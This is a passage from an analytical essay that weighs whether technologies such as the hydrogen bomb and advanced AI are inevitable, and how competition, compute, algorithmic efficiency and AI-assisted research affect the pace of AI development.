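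York's assumption that the Soviet Union would have carried on is better supported. A small Soviet group began studying the hydrogen bomb after intelligence about American research arrived in 1945. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Sakharov, joined the work in June 1948. That was a year and a half before Truman's order, so the order cannot have started the Soviet programme.

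But American research did influence the Soviet programme. Fuchs's 1948 material was so detailed that Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort and enlarged their own programme in response. The American effort was actually small. A leading country can therefore speed up a rival just by studying a technology, if the rival finds out and overestimates the effort.

During the October meeting, Oppenheimer told the physicist Luis Alvarez over lunch that the Soviet Union would build the hydrogen bomb if the United States did, but not otherwise. Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for hoping that American restraint would produce Soviet restraint. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. In their written report, Oppenheimer and the majority made the more careful claim that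 America's fission bombs would still be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union succeeded. York's argument depends only on this weaker claim.

Fermi and Rabi's pledge might have had a better chance, because it asked the Soviet Union for something in return and required no inspectors on Soviet territory. Bundy thinks it could easily have become a proposal to ban hydrogen bomb tests. A ban could have prevented the weapon only before the first test, because nobody could be sure a bomb would work without testing it. Truman's staff never studied the idea, so there is no Soviet response to judge it by.

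### When the key idea would have arrived

York's counterfactual starts the American crash programme three and a half years late and assumes that the Teller-Ulam idea would still have arrived in time. Wellerstein questions this assumption because Teller and Ulam found the idea through active work, and without Truman's order they might have found it much later. Their joint report appeared almost 20 months before the Mike test, and the Soviet designers also needed about a year and a half to get from idea to test. The date of a test therefore depends heavily on when the idea is found.

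In a secret 1952 history that Hirsch and Mathews obtained, Bethe wrote that the discovery "came about by a series of accidents". One was the choice of mechanism for George, a May 1951 test that the Americans added to their plans in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Bethe also thought the discouraging calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up. Truman's order kept the programme going, so without it the idea might have come years later.

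On the other hand, Ulam reached the idea while looking for a better fission bomb, work the advisers wanted to speed up. Fuchs's proposal of 1946 already contained part of it. If Sakharov and his colleagues really found it in 1954 without American help, that also suggests that other physicists could have reached it independently. Someone in the United States would probably have thought of it by the late 1950s, but York's range of September 1955 to April 1956 is too precise.

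If the idea had come late, the Soviet Union might have been the only country with large hydrogen bombs for a while. Wellerstein does not think this would have been intolerable, given the American lead in fission bombs and in the aircraft and bases to deliver them. The United States could also have studied the debris from Soviet tests, as the British did.

### How a leader's advance speeds its rival

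American work on the hydrogen bomb could speed up the Soviet programme in three ways. News of it alarmed Soviet leaders and gave them a reason to spend more. American tests showed Soviet designers that very large bombs were possible. Spies, and perhaps fallout, could also provide clues about the design. If the leading country holds back, its rival has less to fear, less proof that the weapon is possible and less to copy, so restraint by one country can slow both even if the other never agrees to it. AI companies that sell access to their models give followers far more to study than Soviet aircraft could collect by sampling fallout.

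How much a leader's restraint slows a rival depends on how much the rival relies on the leader's work. Sakharov's layered bomb was an original Soviet design, and American restraint in 1950 would probably not have delayed it much. Truman also could not have taken back the information Fuchs had already given the Soviets. Restraint delays the leader's own work too, which is a disadvantage if the rival turns out to need little help.

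The history of the hydrogen bomb also weakens the common argument that a country should hurry because its rival is close behind. Strauss thought Truman's order had come just in time for that reason, but if York is even partly right, American tests were one reason the Soviet Union was so close.

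## The argument that AI will be built whatever anyone chooses

Edward Teller thought people could delay the hydrogen bomb by some years but not prevent it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make a similar claim about AI systems that can do every job a person does. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Without the examples, their argument has five steps:

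1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and somebody invents it soon after those prerequisites exist.
2. Societies that have no contact with each other develop the same basic technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. Attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage that nothing else can provide.
4. AI that fully replaces human workers offers such an advantage.
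5. Therefore somebody will build it, and the rest of us can only choose whether to hurry or to wait.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for a job there. An engineer who believes the essay's conclusion has one less reason to turn the job down. That is a reason to check each step of its argument closely, though it doesn't show that any step is wrong.

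The claims about prerequisites and separate societies describe technical momentum. The claim about restraint depends on competition, because countries and companies give up restraint when they fear falling behind, much as Japan did in Dafoe's account. So someone could accept that AI will be built whatever anyone chooses and still think the reason is rivalry between companies or states.

### Inventions with several inventors

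In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passing an electric current through the liquid. The process needs a lot of current, which industrial generators had only recently made affordable, so the case fits the claim about prerequisites well. The sociologist Robert Merton thought independent discovery by more than one person was normal, and that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed explaining.

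The jet engine fits this argument less well. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first engines within weeks of each other in the spring of 1937, though von Ohain's engine flew in 1939 and Whittle's only in 1941. Whittle had patented his design in 1930 but for years lacked the money to build it. By the late 1930s aircraft makers in both countries wanted faster planes, so shared demand could explain the coincidence in 1937 as well as shared knowledge could.

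*Convergence*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants*, describes how six teams separately derived the four-factor formula, which shows whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself, around the time of the Second World War. One team was in France, one in Germany, one in the Soviet Union and three in the United States. Secrecy kept most of them apart, but they all started from the discovery of nuclear fission, which German scientists had published in early 1939. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart found that four of the teams treated the formula as mere theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those went on to make the bomb. Which country got the bomb first, and when, depended on much more than finding the formula.

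### What a list of successes leaves out

The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists of simultaneous discoveries, 1,546 cases in all, and counted how many had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. According to Kelly, the counts fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. If μ people on average make a given discovery in some period, the probability that exactly k people make it is

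P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

Kelly takes the fit as a sign that discoverers are largely interchangeable. But the formula also gives a probability for k = 0, the case of discoveries that nobody made in the period, and no list can include those.

| Average number of inventors (μ) | Nobody invents it | One person does | Two or more do | Share of actual inventions with two or more inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
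| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If the number of inventors per possible invention follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, more than a third of possible inventions have not been made, even though 42% of those on record have at least two inventors. Simultaneous invention shows that one inventor's death or change of mind often makes little difference. It can show that everything feasible gets invented only if it is so common that inventions with a single inventor are rare.

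Merton thought simultaneous discovery was common, and that most of the evidence had disappeared because researchers drop a project when somebody else publishes first. Kelly cites a 1974 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, in which 46% of 1,718 American scientists said that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and 16% said three or more times. These figures cover whole careers, so they can be high even if few discoveries are made twice. If a scientist publishes 20 papers and each has a 5% chance of being somebody else's discovery too, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Kelly also cites a study of patent disputes in which both sides had a working model within six months of each other 45% of the time, but that sample excludes inventions with only one claimant.

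Some inventions also came long after they became possible. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a chart of more than 1,550 technologies and the connections between them. Many of the dependencies are clearly real. Weather forecasting depended on the telegraph, because before it, news of a storm travelled no faster than the storm. But a prerequisite sets only the earliest possible date. People have blown glass for about 2,000 years, yet the first evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, so apparently nobody noticed this obvious use for some 1,300 years.

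Long gaps like this are less likely now. Kelly notes that the time between the first and last of a set of simultaneous discoveries has been shrinking for centuries. Far more people are looking, and they hear about each other's results sooner. AI attracts an enormous number of researchers, so it probably resembles the bottom row of the table more than the top one. That supports Barnett and colleagues, but it depends on the size of the effort, which people choose.

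### How soon GPT-4 followed its compute

The essay's main AI example is OpenAI's GPT-4. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that enough compute to train such a model first existed around 2020. They take the two-year gap before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 as evidence that inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do.

One case is weak evidence. It also isn't clear that compute was the last prerequisite to arrive, or that it arrived independently of anyone's choices. Nvidia's revenue rose partly because companies chose to spend money on training neural networks. Two years is not a short time in this field, since Chinese models trailed American ones by only seven months on average in Epoch AI's comparison. If a two-year wait counts as "soon", somebody could delay a capability by a year or more without contradicting the claim.

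In *Technocalvinism*, a guest essay for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago picks out three decisions that he thinks sped up AI before it was commercially worthwhile. Google published its design for the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Donors who expected no return pledged a billion dollars to start OpenAI as a nonprofit. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Like the people he criticises, Drago has a commercial interest, as he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to help individuals compete with automation.

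His examples show that choices affected the dates, but he overestimates how much. He says these choices brought general AI decades closer, citing the fact that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020. But forecasts can also shorten because forecasters had overestimated how hard the problem was. If Google had kept the transformer secret, researchers elsewhere might have found something similar within a few years, as happened with many of the inventions on Simonton's lists.

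### Societies that had no contact

When Hernán Cortés reached the New World in 1519, its peoples had been developing separately from those of Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues write that the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, monumental stone buildings, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. On his blog The Technium, Kelly makes the more specific claim that technologies on separate continents converged on a set order.

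Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. Some historians attribute this to the lack of suitable animals. Drago doubts it, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto their backs instead of harnessing them to carts. In steep country, a loaded llama may have been more useful than a cart. Barnett and colleagues allow for local differences, as when Mesopotamians wrote on clay and Egyptians on papyrus. But if the best solution depends on where people live, there are several efficient solutions, and the claim that history has one path becomes vaguer.

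The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas discusses harder cases for the claim about convergence in *No True Scotland*. Cahokia, a Native American city near present-day St Louis, dominated its region without any writing system. Pacific navigators used charts made of sticks as memory aids. Excluding such societies as not truly technological would be circular, because if we define a civilisation by its writing and stone monuments, all civilisations have them by definition. Maas adds that historians mostly see what lasted. In the second century, in what is now Peshawar, the Kushan built wooden towers hundreds of feet tall, which repeatedly burned down after lightning strikes and left little trace. Some of the technologies that would contradict the claim about convergence may also have vanished.

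Maas accepts that recent societies similar to our own are a better guide. Heilbroner went further in a later essay, arguing that the path of technical change became much more regular under capitalism. Maas answers that historians still disagree about what made the industrial revolution possible. If cheap coal was the main cause, few of the earlier technologies mattered, but if the printing press was, the steps that led to printing mattered a great deal.

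In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy takes a position between the two sides. He thinks existing technologies can be combined in so many ways that inventors explore only some of them, and that technologies with an early lead tend to keep it, often for accidental reasons. But only a few of the combinations may be useful, and people can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. Clancy concludes that choices strongly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, while the major types tend to appear eventually. That seems about right for the ancient cases, but they are weak evidence about the pace of frontier AI, whose developers are never isolated from one another.

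### Technologies that people left alone

Barnett and colleagues give several examples of failed restraint. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Catholic monarchies censored printers but did not stop Protestantism. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In each case, a government failed to contain something that already existed. Deciding not to make something in the first place may be easier, since there are no designs or copies to smuggle yet.

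Barnett and colleagues respond to two apparent examples of successful restraint, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries can do without nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams also produce electricity. Cloning, they say, would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

The answer on nuclear power is mostly convincing. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list from a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the value of the nuclear power that some countries gave up at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives. That is a large loss, but a rich country can bear it. Drago uses the energy industry to argue that whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on whether people decide to create one. Solar and wind power were once far too expensive to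 replace fossil fuels, and governments and investors paid to develop them until they could compete.

Barnett and colleagues would answer that in AI there can be no such substitute. Any tool that needs a human operator is limited by the number of humans. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago hopes that people working with AI can compete for a long time, and in 2025 he could point to how unreliable autonomous agents were. That evidence is out of date, because by late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His case now depends on tools that nobody has yet shown to be competitive.

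Human cloning is more of a problem for Barnett and colleagues because it contradicts their broader claim that inventions come soon after their prerequisites. Scientists have known how to clone a mammal from an adult cell since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, but there is no confirmed human clone. The narrower claim, that people cannot resist quick and overwhelming advantages, is consistent with this, because a government that cloned its best scientists would wait twenty years for the results. Drago argues that Barnett and colleagues begin with a claim about all technologies and retreat to a claim about the decisive ones when they reach the exceptions.

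AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Two of the cases it has investigated involve far more money than nuclear power. AI Impacts values geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It estimates that testing COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers would have saved a similar sum and 100,000 to a million lives.

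Neither case transfers easily to AI. The benefits of a cooler climate would go to many countries, and the country that acted would gain no lead over the rest. Vaccine companies would have profited from faster trials, but ethics committees had to approve them. A committee is held responsible if a volunteer dies but gets no credit for the lives a faster vaccine saves. An AI company keeps much of the benefit of its work and rarely needs anyone's approval. Still, the examples show that the size of a potential gain is not enough to predict whether people will pursue it.

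Maas has compiled about 160 candidate cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned, many of which still need analysis. Some of his explanations are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a taste for touring and the masculine image of petrol cars, but petrol cars could also travel much further. More persuasively, he points out in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people at the time regarded many of the abandoned technologies as nearly inevitable. Unbuilt weapons get little attention in histories, so we probably underestimate how often governments have held back.

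His most relevant example is nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues call the true test of whether humanity can control technology. By Maas's count, states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 programmes and abandoned most of them. This shows much more restraint than the essay implies, though several states had outside help. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, stopped under pressure from the United States, which also protected them.

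Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes did not prevent the bomb from existing, because one successful programme was enough. Suppose ten actors could build a technology, and each has a 90% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. This is a good reason to doubt that uncoordinated restraint can keep a technology from being built. But actors don't have to decide independently. A law, an agreement or a frightening accident could change all their minds at once, and a shortage of chips could stop most of them whatever they wanted.

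Maas himself doubts that AI is a promising candidate for restraint. The technologies that one country gave up alone tended to need long development, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. Often a single institution controlled them or the public disliked them. AI, by contrast, earns money at every stage, and many companies work on it. Maas largely agrees with Barnett and colleagues on the narrow claim that AI is hard to give up.

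The claim that AI offers an overwhelming advantage also assumes that whoever builds it can control it. If a system that replaced every worker did not reliably do what its owner wanted, building it first could be a disadvantage. A government that understood this would have a selfish reason to hold back, which is a stronger motive than most of the people in Maas's cases had. Rivals might still disagree about the danger, and the least worried could go ahead.

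### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed a more careful version of the idea, the "Technological Completion Conjecture", in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

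The conjecture applies only if development continues, so a collapse of civilisation or a permanent end to research would not refute it. It still applies if one kind of research is banned while other research continues. Bostrom expects that people would eventually get round such a gap, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding had made the neglected route so easy that it would take very little effort.

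He identifies two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort ever achieves it. Or people might continue research indefinitely without ever developing the one technology that would provide some important capability. Human cloning could turn out to be a case of the second kind, but nobody can know that yet, because history can only show that a technology has been absent so far.

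Bostrom claims much less than Barnett and colleagues do. His conjecture is about basic capabilities, not particular inventions, so it could be true even if every society built different machines in a different order. He allows that the industrial revolution might have happened at another time or not at all, and that funding one line of research instead of another brings its results sooner. Obtaining a capability also does not mean that anybody will use it. The United States could have built a far larger bomb than any it tested, and Teller had plans for one of 10 gigatons, but it never did.

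Because the conjecture has no date, almost no evidence could refute it. Drago makes the same complaint about Mechanize's argument, since its defenders can say that any technology people leave unbuilt was not decisive and any that comes late was only delayed. Barnett and colleagues could meet this objection by fixing the criteria in advance, so that a technology counts only if it offers an advantage that is quick, overwhelming and unavailable from any substitute. None of the examples from AI Impacts, Maas or Drago clearly meets all three criteria and has stayed unbuilt, which gives the argument some support. But few technologies meet all three, so the evidence for the rule comes mainly from nuclear weapons.

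### Knowledge that can disappear

All these arguments assume that knowledge accumulates. Donald MacKenzie, who studied missile accuracy, and his colleague Graham Spinardi questioned this assumption for nuclear weapons, using a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, defines explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it.

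In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Later builders would have to reinvent much of the craft. Their newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives some of the evidence. Klaus Fuchs, the spy at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. The Soviet Union set out to copy it, with excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but took slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, though several British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos.

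Both comparisons are imperfect. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge took a massive effort, so it is hard to say how much of the four years went on skills rather than plutonium. They also would not deny that someone could quickly build a crude device by taking short cuts.

The Nth Country Experiment, a secret American project of the 1960s, suggests that design is the easier part of making a nuclear weapon. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, the Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper within about three years, but they never had to build the weapon, and much of the tacit knowledge is in the building. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie,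 2023) accordingly treats disarmament as dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, with the loss of tacit knowledge only one part of the process.

If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, skills decay during a halt, so a restarted programme begins from further back. The effect could be weaker in AI, because people would still know how to run the models that Chinese companies have already published. The skill of training a much better model could be lost more easily. Drago notes that Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars, and reportedly added another half billion when he refused. A company would hardly pay that for knowledge it could get from published papers, though it might partly be paying to keep the researcher from a rival. If AI systems come to do most of the research themselves, even this knowledge might survive a halt, because it would be stored in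 files.

Lost skills make restraint last longer, but they do not make it permanent while anyone wants to restart and has the money. For example, Drago says that builders went nearly two thousand years without the recipe for Roman concrete, and that researchers have only recently learned to recreate it.

### Why the date remains open

Drago calls the argument technocalvinism, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Calvin still preached to convert people, and Marx wrote a pamphlet to encourage a revolution he regarded as a law of history. Drago thinks people who truly believed in inevitability wouldn't bother persuading others. This is one of his weaker points, because Barnett and colleagues say that effort can hasten or delay the outcome.

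But if effort affects the timing, people have an important choice to make. Barnett and colleagues want to hurry because they expect automation to produce medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. On their own view, then, delaying automation by ten years would be one of the most consequential things anybody could do. Someone who expects automation to be dangerous could accept all five steps and want those same ten years to prepare for it.

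*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a writer who also thinks technology largely determines what societies are like, argues that how a change happens matters as well as its outcome. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Taking the stream comparison literally, the writer notes that much water sits in lakes and glaciers, some of it for a million years. The writer still would not want the United States to stop AI development alone.

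The argument also treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. Its evidence comes from societies that mostly competed with each other, and future societies might be better at making and keeping agreements. Barnett and colleagues could reasonably answer that such a change might take a century, while the AI they have in mind could arrive within a decade or two. But delaying that AI would allow more time for coordination to improve, and so could make permanent restraint more likely.

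In the probability model behind simultaneous invention, a discovery can be nearly certain while its date still depends on how much effort people put in. Suppose that people working at full effort have the same chance of making a discovery each year and would take ten years on average. The chance that nobody has made it after fifty years is e^(−5), less than 1%. If half the effort halves the yearly chance, the average wait becomes twenty years, and the chance that nobody has made the discovery after fifty years is e^(−2.5), about 8%. After a century, that chance is also below 1%. Someone looking back from far enough in the future would call the discovery inevitable in both cases, even though it took ten years longer on average with half the effort.

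The calculation exaggerates the effect of cutting effort, because AI progress is not a single lucky discovery and half the researchers would probably make more than half the progress by trying the best ideas first. But the general point holds, and rivalry between states can affect the timing in the same way. Drago's example is the Apollo programme. The United States went to the Moon because of its contest with the Soviet Union, well before there was any commercial reason to go, and after 1972 nobody landed there again for more than half a century. Apollo also benefited computing by giving the makers of integrated circuits a steady early customer. Somebody would very likely have developed those circuits anyway, but might have found it harder to pay for the work without the contest.

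## What companies and engineers contribute to the pace of AI

If the date of an invention depends on how much effort people put into it, the pace of frontier AI depends on who is working on it and why they continue. Most of these people work for companies, which buy compute and whose engineers look for methods that get more out of it.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of compute. Multiplying it by compute gives effective compute. A company that uses four times as much compute as last year, with methods that are three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. Its new model should be about as good as one built with last year's methods and twelve times last year's compute.

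Estimates of how fast AI methods improve have risen. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gave a guess of 4.5-fold a year, partly because developers were getting more out of reinforcement learning and better data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold. They combined many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, into a single scale so they could compare models that had never taken the same test.

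Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency sixfold in a year, effective compute grows 24-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the natural way to compare rates that multiply, efficiency accounts for 56% of that growth and compute for 44%.

Compute may have contributed much less at one leading company, Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has clarified that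 the count of operations includes reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10^25 operations. If compute had grown fourfold every year since then, a frontier model of 2026 would have needed about 5 × 10^27. Some Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than a fiftieth of that, so most of their advantage over GPT-4 must have come from better methods and data. However, GPT-4's total is an outside estimate, and Kaplan says such estimates have been too high for Claude. Vladimir Nesov also points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more.

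Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. Some methods also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network at a time, might be 1.1 times as efficient as a standard design in a small training run and four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger.

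Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that most of the measured gains in training efficiency are of this kind. If so, the sixfold figure includes gains that nobody would have seen without bigger computers, and companies that stopped buying compute would also improve their methods more slowly. Davidson thinks this distorts the companies' measurements only a little, because they probably measure every few months.

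### Who pays

Nearly all the money for AI is private. In February 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected $175 billion to $185 billion. Much of this pays for data centres and chips, though Amazon's figure also covers its warehouses. The more than $7 billion counted for federal AI contracts leaves out research grants and probably anything secret, but even ten times that amount would be less than half of Amazon's planned spending.

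The spending has led to larger data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. These companies could therefore keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, if they could outbid other users.

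Customers pay for a growing part of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Todd describes a loop in which better models bring in revenue, which buys compute, which produces better models. This loop does not require government involvement, although a government can stop it.

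### From the transformer to reasoning models

Three technical steps stand out, and each made the next easier to foresee. The first was the transformer, which a team at Google published in 2017. Earlier language networks, called LSTMs, read a text one word at a time. A transformer works on all the words at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The team was trying to improve machine translation, a service Google already offered. It built on attention, a technique for linking related words that university researchers had introduced three years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the change from LSTMs to transformers as huge, with an advantage that grows with scale.

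Google had a product to improve, but in 2017 it published the transformer design openly, as a university would. By the following year, OpenAI had built its first GPT model on it.

Because transformers kept getting better as they grew, it made sense to measure how much better. Kaplan, working with OpenAI, did this with several colleagues in a 2020 paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. Over a wide range it followed

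L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the compute used in training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. This is a small return, but a dependable one, and a company could now estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying to train it.

Curiosity and money both contributed to this step. Kaplan began as a theoretical physicist, and in the profile that accompanies his talk *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025), he says that fundamental questions about the universe, intelligence and the mind drew him to AI. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI six months before the paper appeared, and OpenAI needed to know whether larger models would be worth the price.

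The third step was the reasoning model. Researchers had noticed that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, with reinforcement learning that rewarded steps leading to correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. Those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

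Commercial competition is easiest to see in this last step. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1 and explained its method publicly. The hydrogen bomb is a useful comparison, because DeepSeek knew that such a model was possible but had to work out how to build one. The short gap suggests that several companies were already close.

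There is no public sign that any of the three steps began with a government request, though states had paid for some of the university research behind them.

The sequence looks more orderly in hindsight than it did at the time. The scaling formula predicted the loss but not which abilities a lower loss would bring, and it was wrong about how to divide compute between model size and training text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how developers followed the formula until 2022, when new research showed that they should have been training smaller models on more text. Some of the best-funded laboratories in the world had made this mistake for two years and their models still improved, so progress did not depend much on any one decision being right. But spending was rising quickly throughout, so this is poor evidence of what would have happened on a fixed budget.

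### Competition between companies

Companies also hurry because customers leave. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates a "Red Queen rate", named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The formula is

θ(1 − s)g

where θ is how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the model's share of the market and g is how fast the frontier advances. The result is about 2.3 on a logarithmic scale per year. A model that never improves would keep e^(−2.3), or about 10%, of its usage after twelve months. Allowing for the uncertainty in θ alone, the share could be anywhere from 3% to a third.

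The estimate is for individual versions of models, and many customers who leave an old version may move to the same company's newer one. The rate therefore overstates how much a company would lose to its rivals by pausing for a year. Even so, a company could ignore the rate only if its customers were very loyal, and this commercial pressure doesn't depend on foreign governments.

The Interconnects commentary *State of play of AI progress* describes steep industrial competition as likely the biggest driver of progress in 2025. It adds "(or international competition!)", which leaves open how much each contributes.

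Competition also slows progress, because companies stop sharing what they know. Google published the transformer, but a frontier company is unlikely to publish a comparable discovery today. When the evaluation organisation METR wrote about Anthropic's research in November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even the training totals that Kaplan disclosed are normally secret. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that publishing them hurt the company's competitive position, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Each company might move faster if they all pooled their methods.

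Some leaders of AI companies say they would prefer a slower race. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI published its evidence that AI was speeding up its own research on the same weekend. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures, including those on compute use, to change if companies coordinated on pace. Executives have reasons to make such statements even if they don't mean them, but if they do, part of the current speed comes from competition and would disappear without it.

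### AI that speeds up AI research

Technical momentum would be strongest if AI helped to build better AI, because progress could then accelerate without any new pressure from rivals. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, so the important questions are how much of the research AI now does and whether this is making the research faster.

OpenAI has published the most detail about the first question. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Kahn described the 3.1 figure as days of research output, but it measures how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for a long time without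 achieving much.

OpenAI had an AI system judge whether the agents' sessions had succeeded and sort them by how long the work would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in the last six months people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and watched over training runs, and did very little of the high-level planning.

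OpenAI's follow-up of November 2026, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. By then the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day, about four times the August figure.

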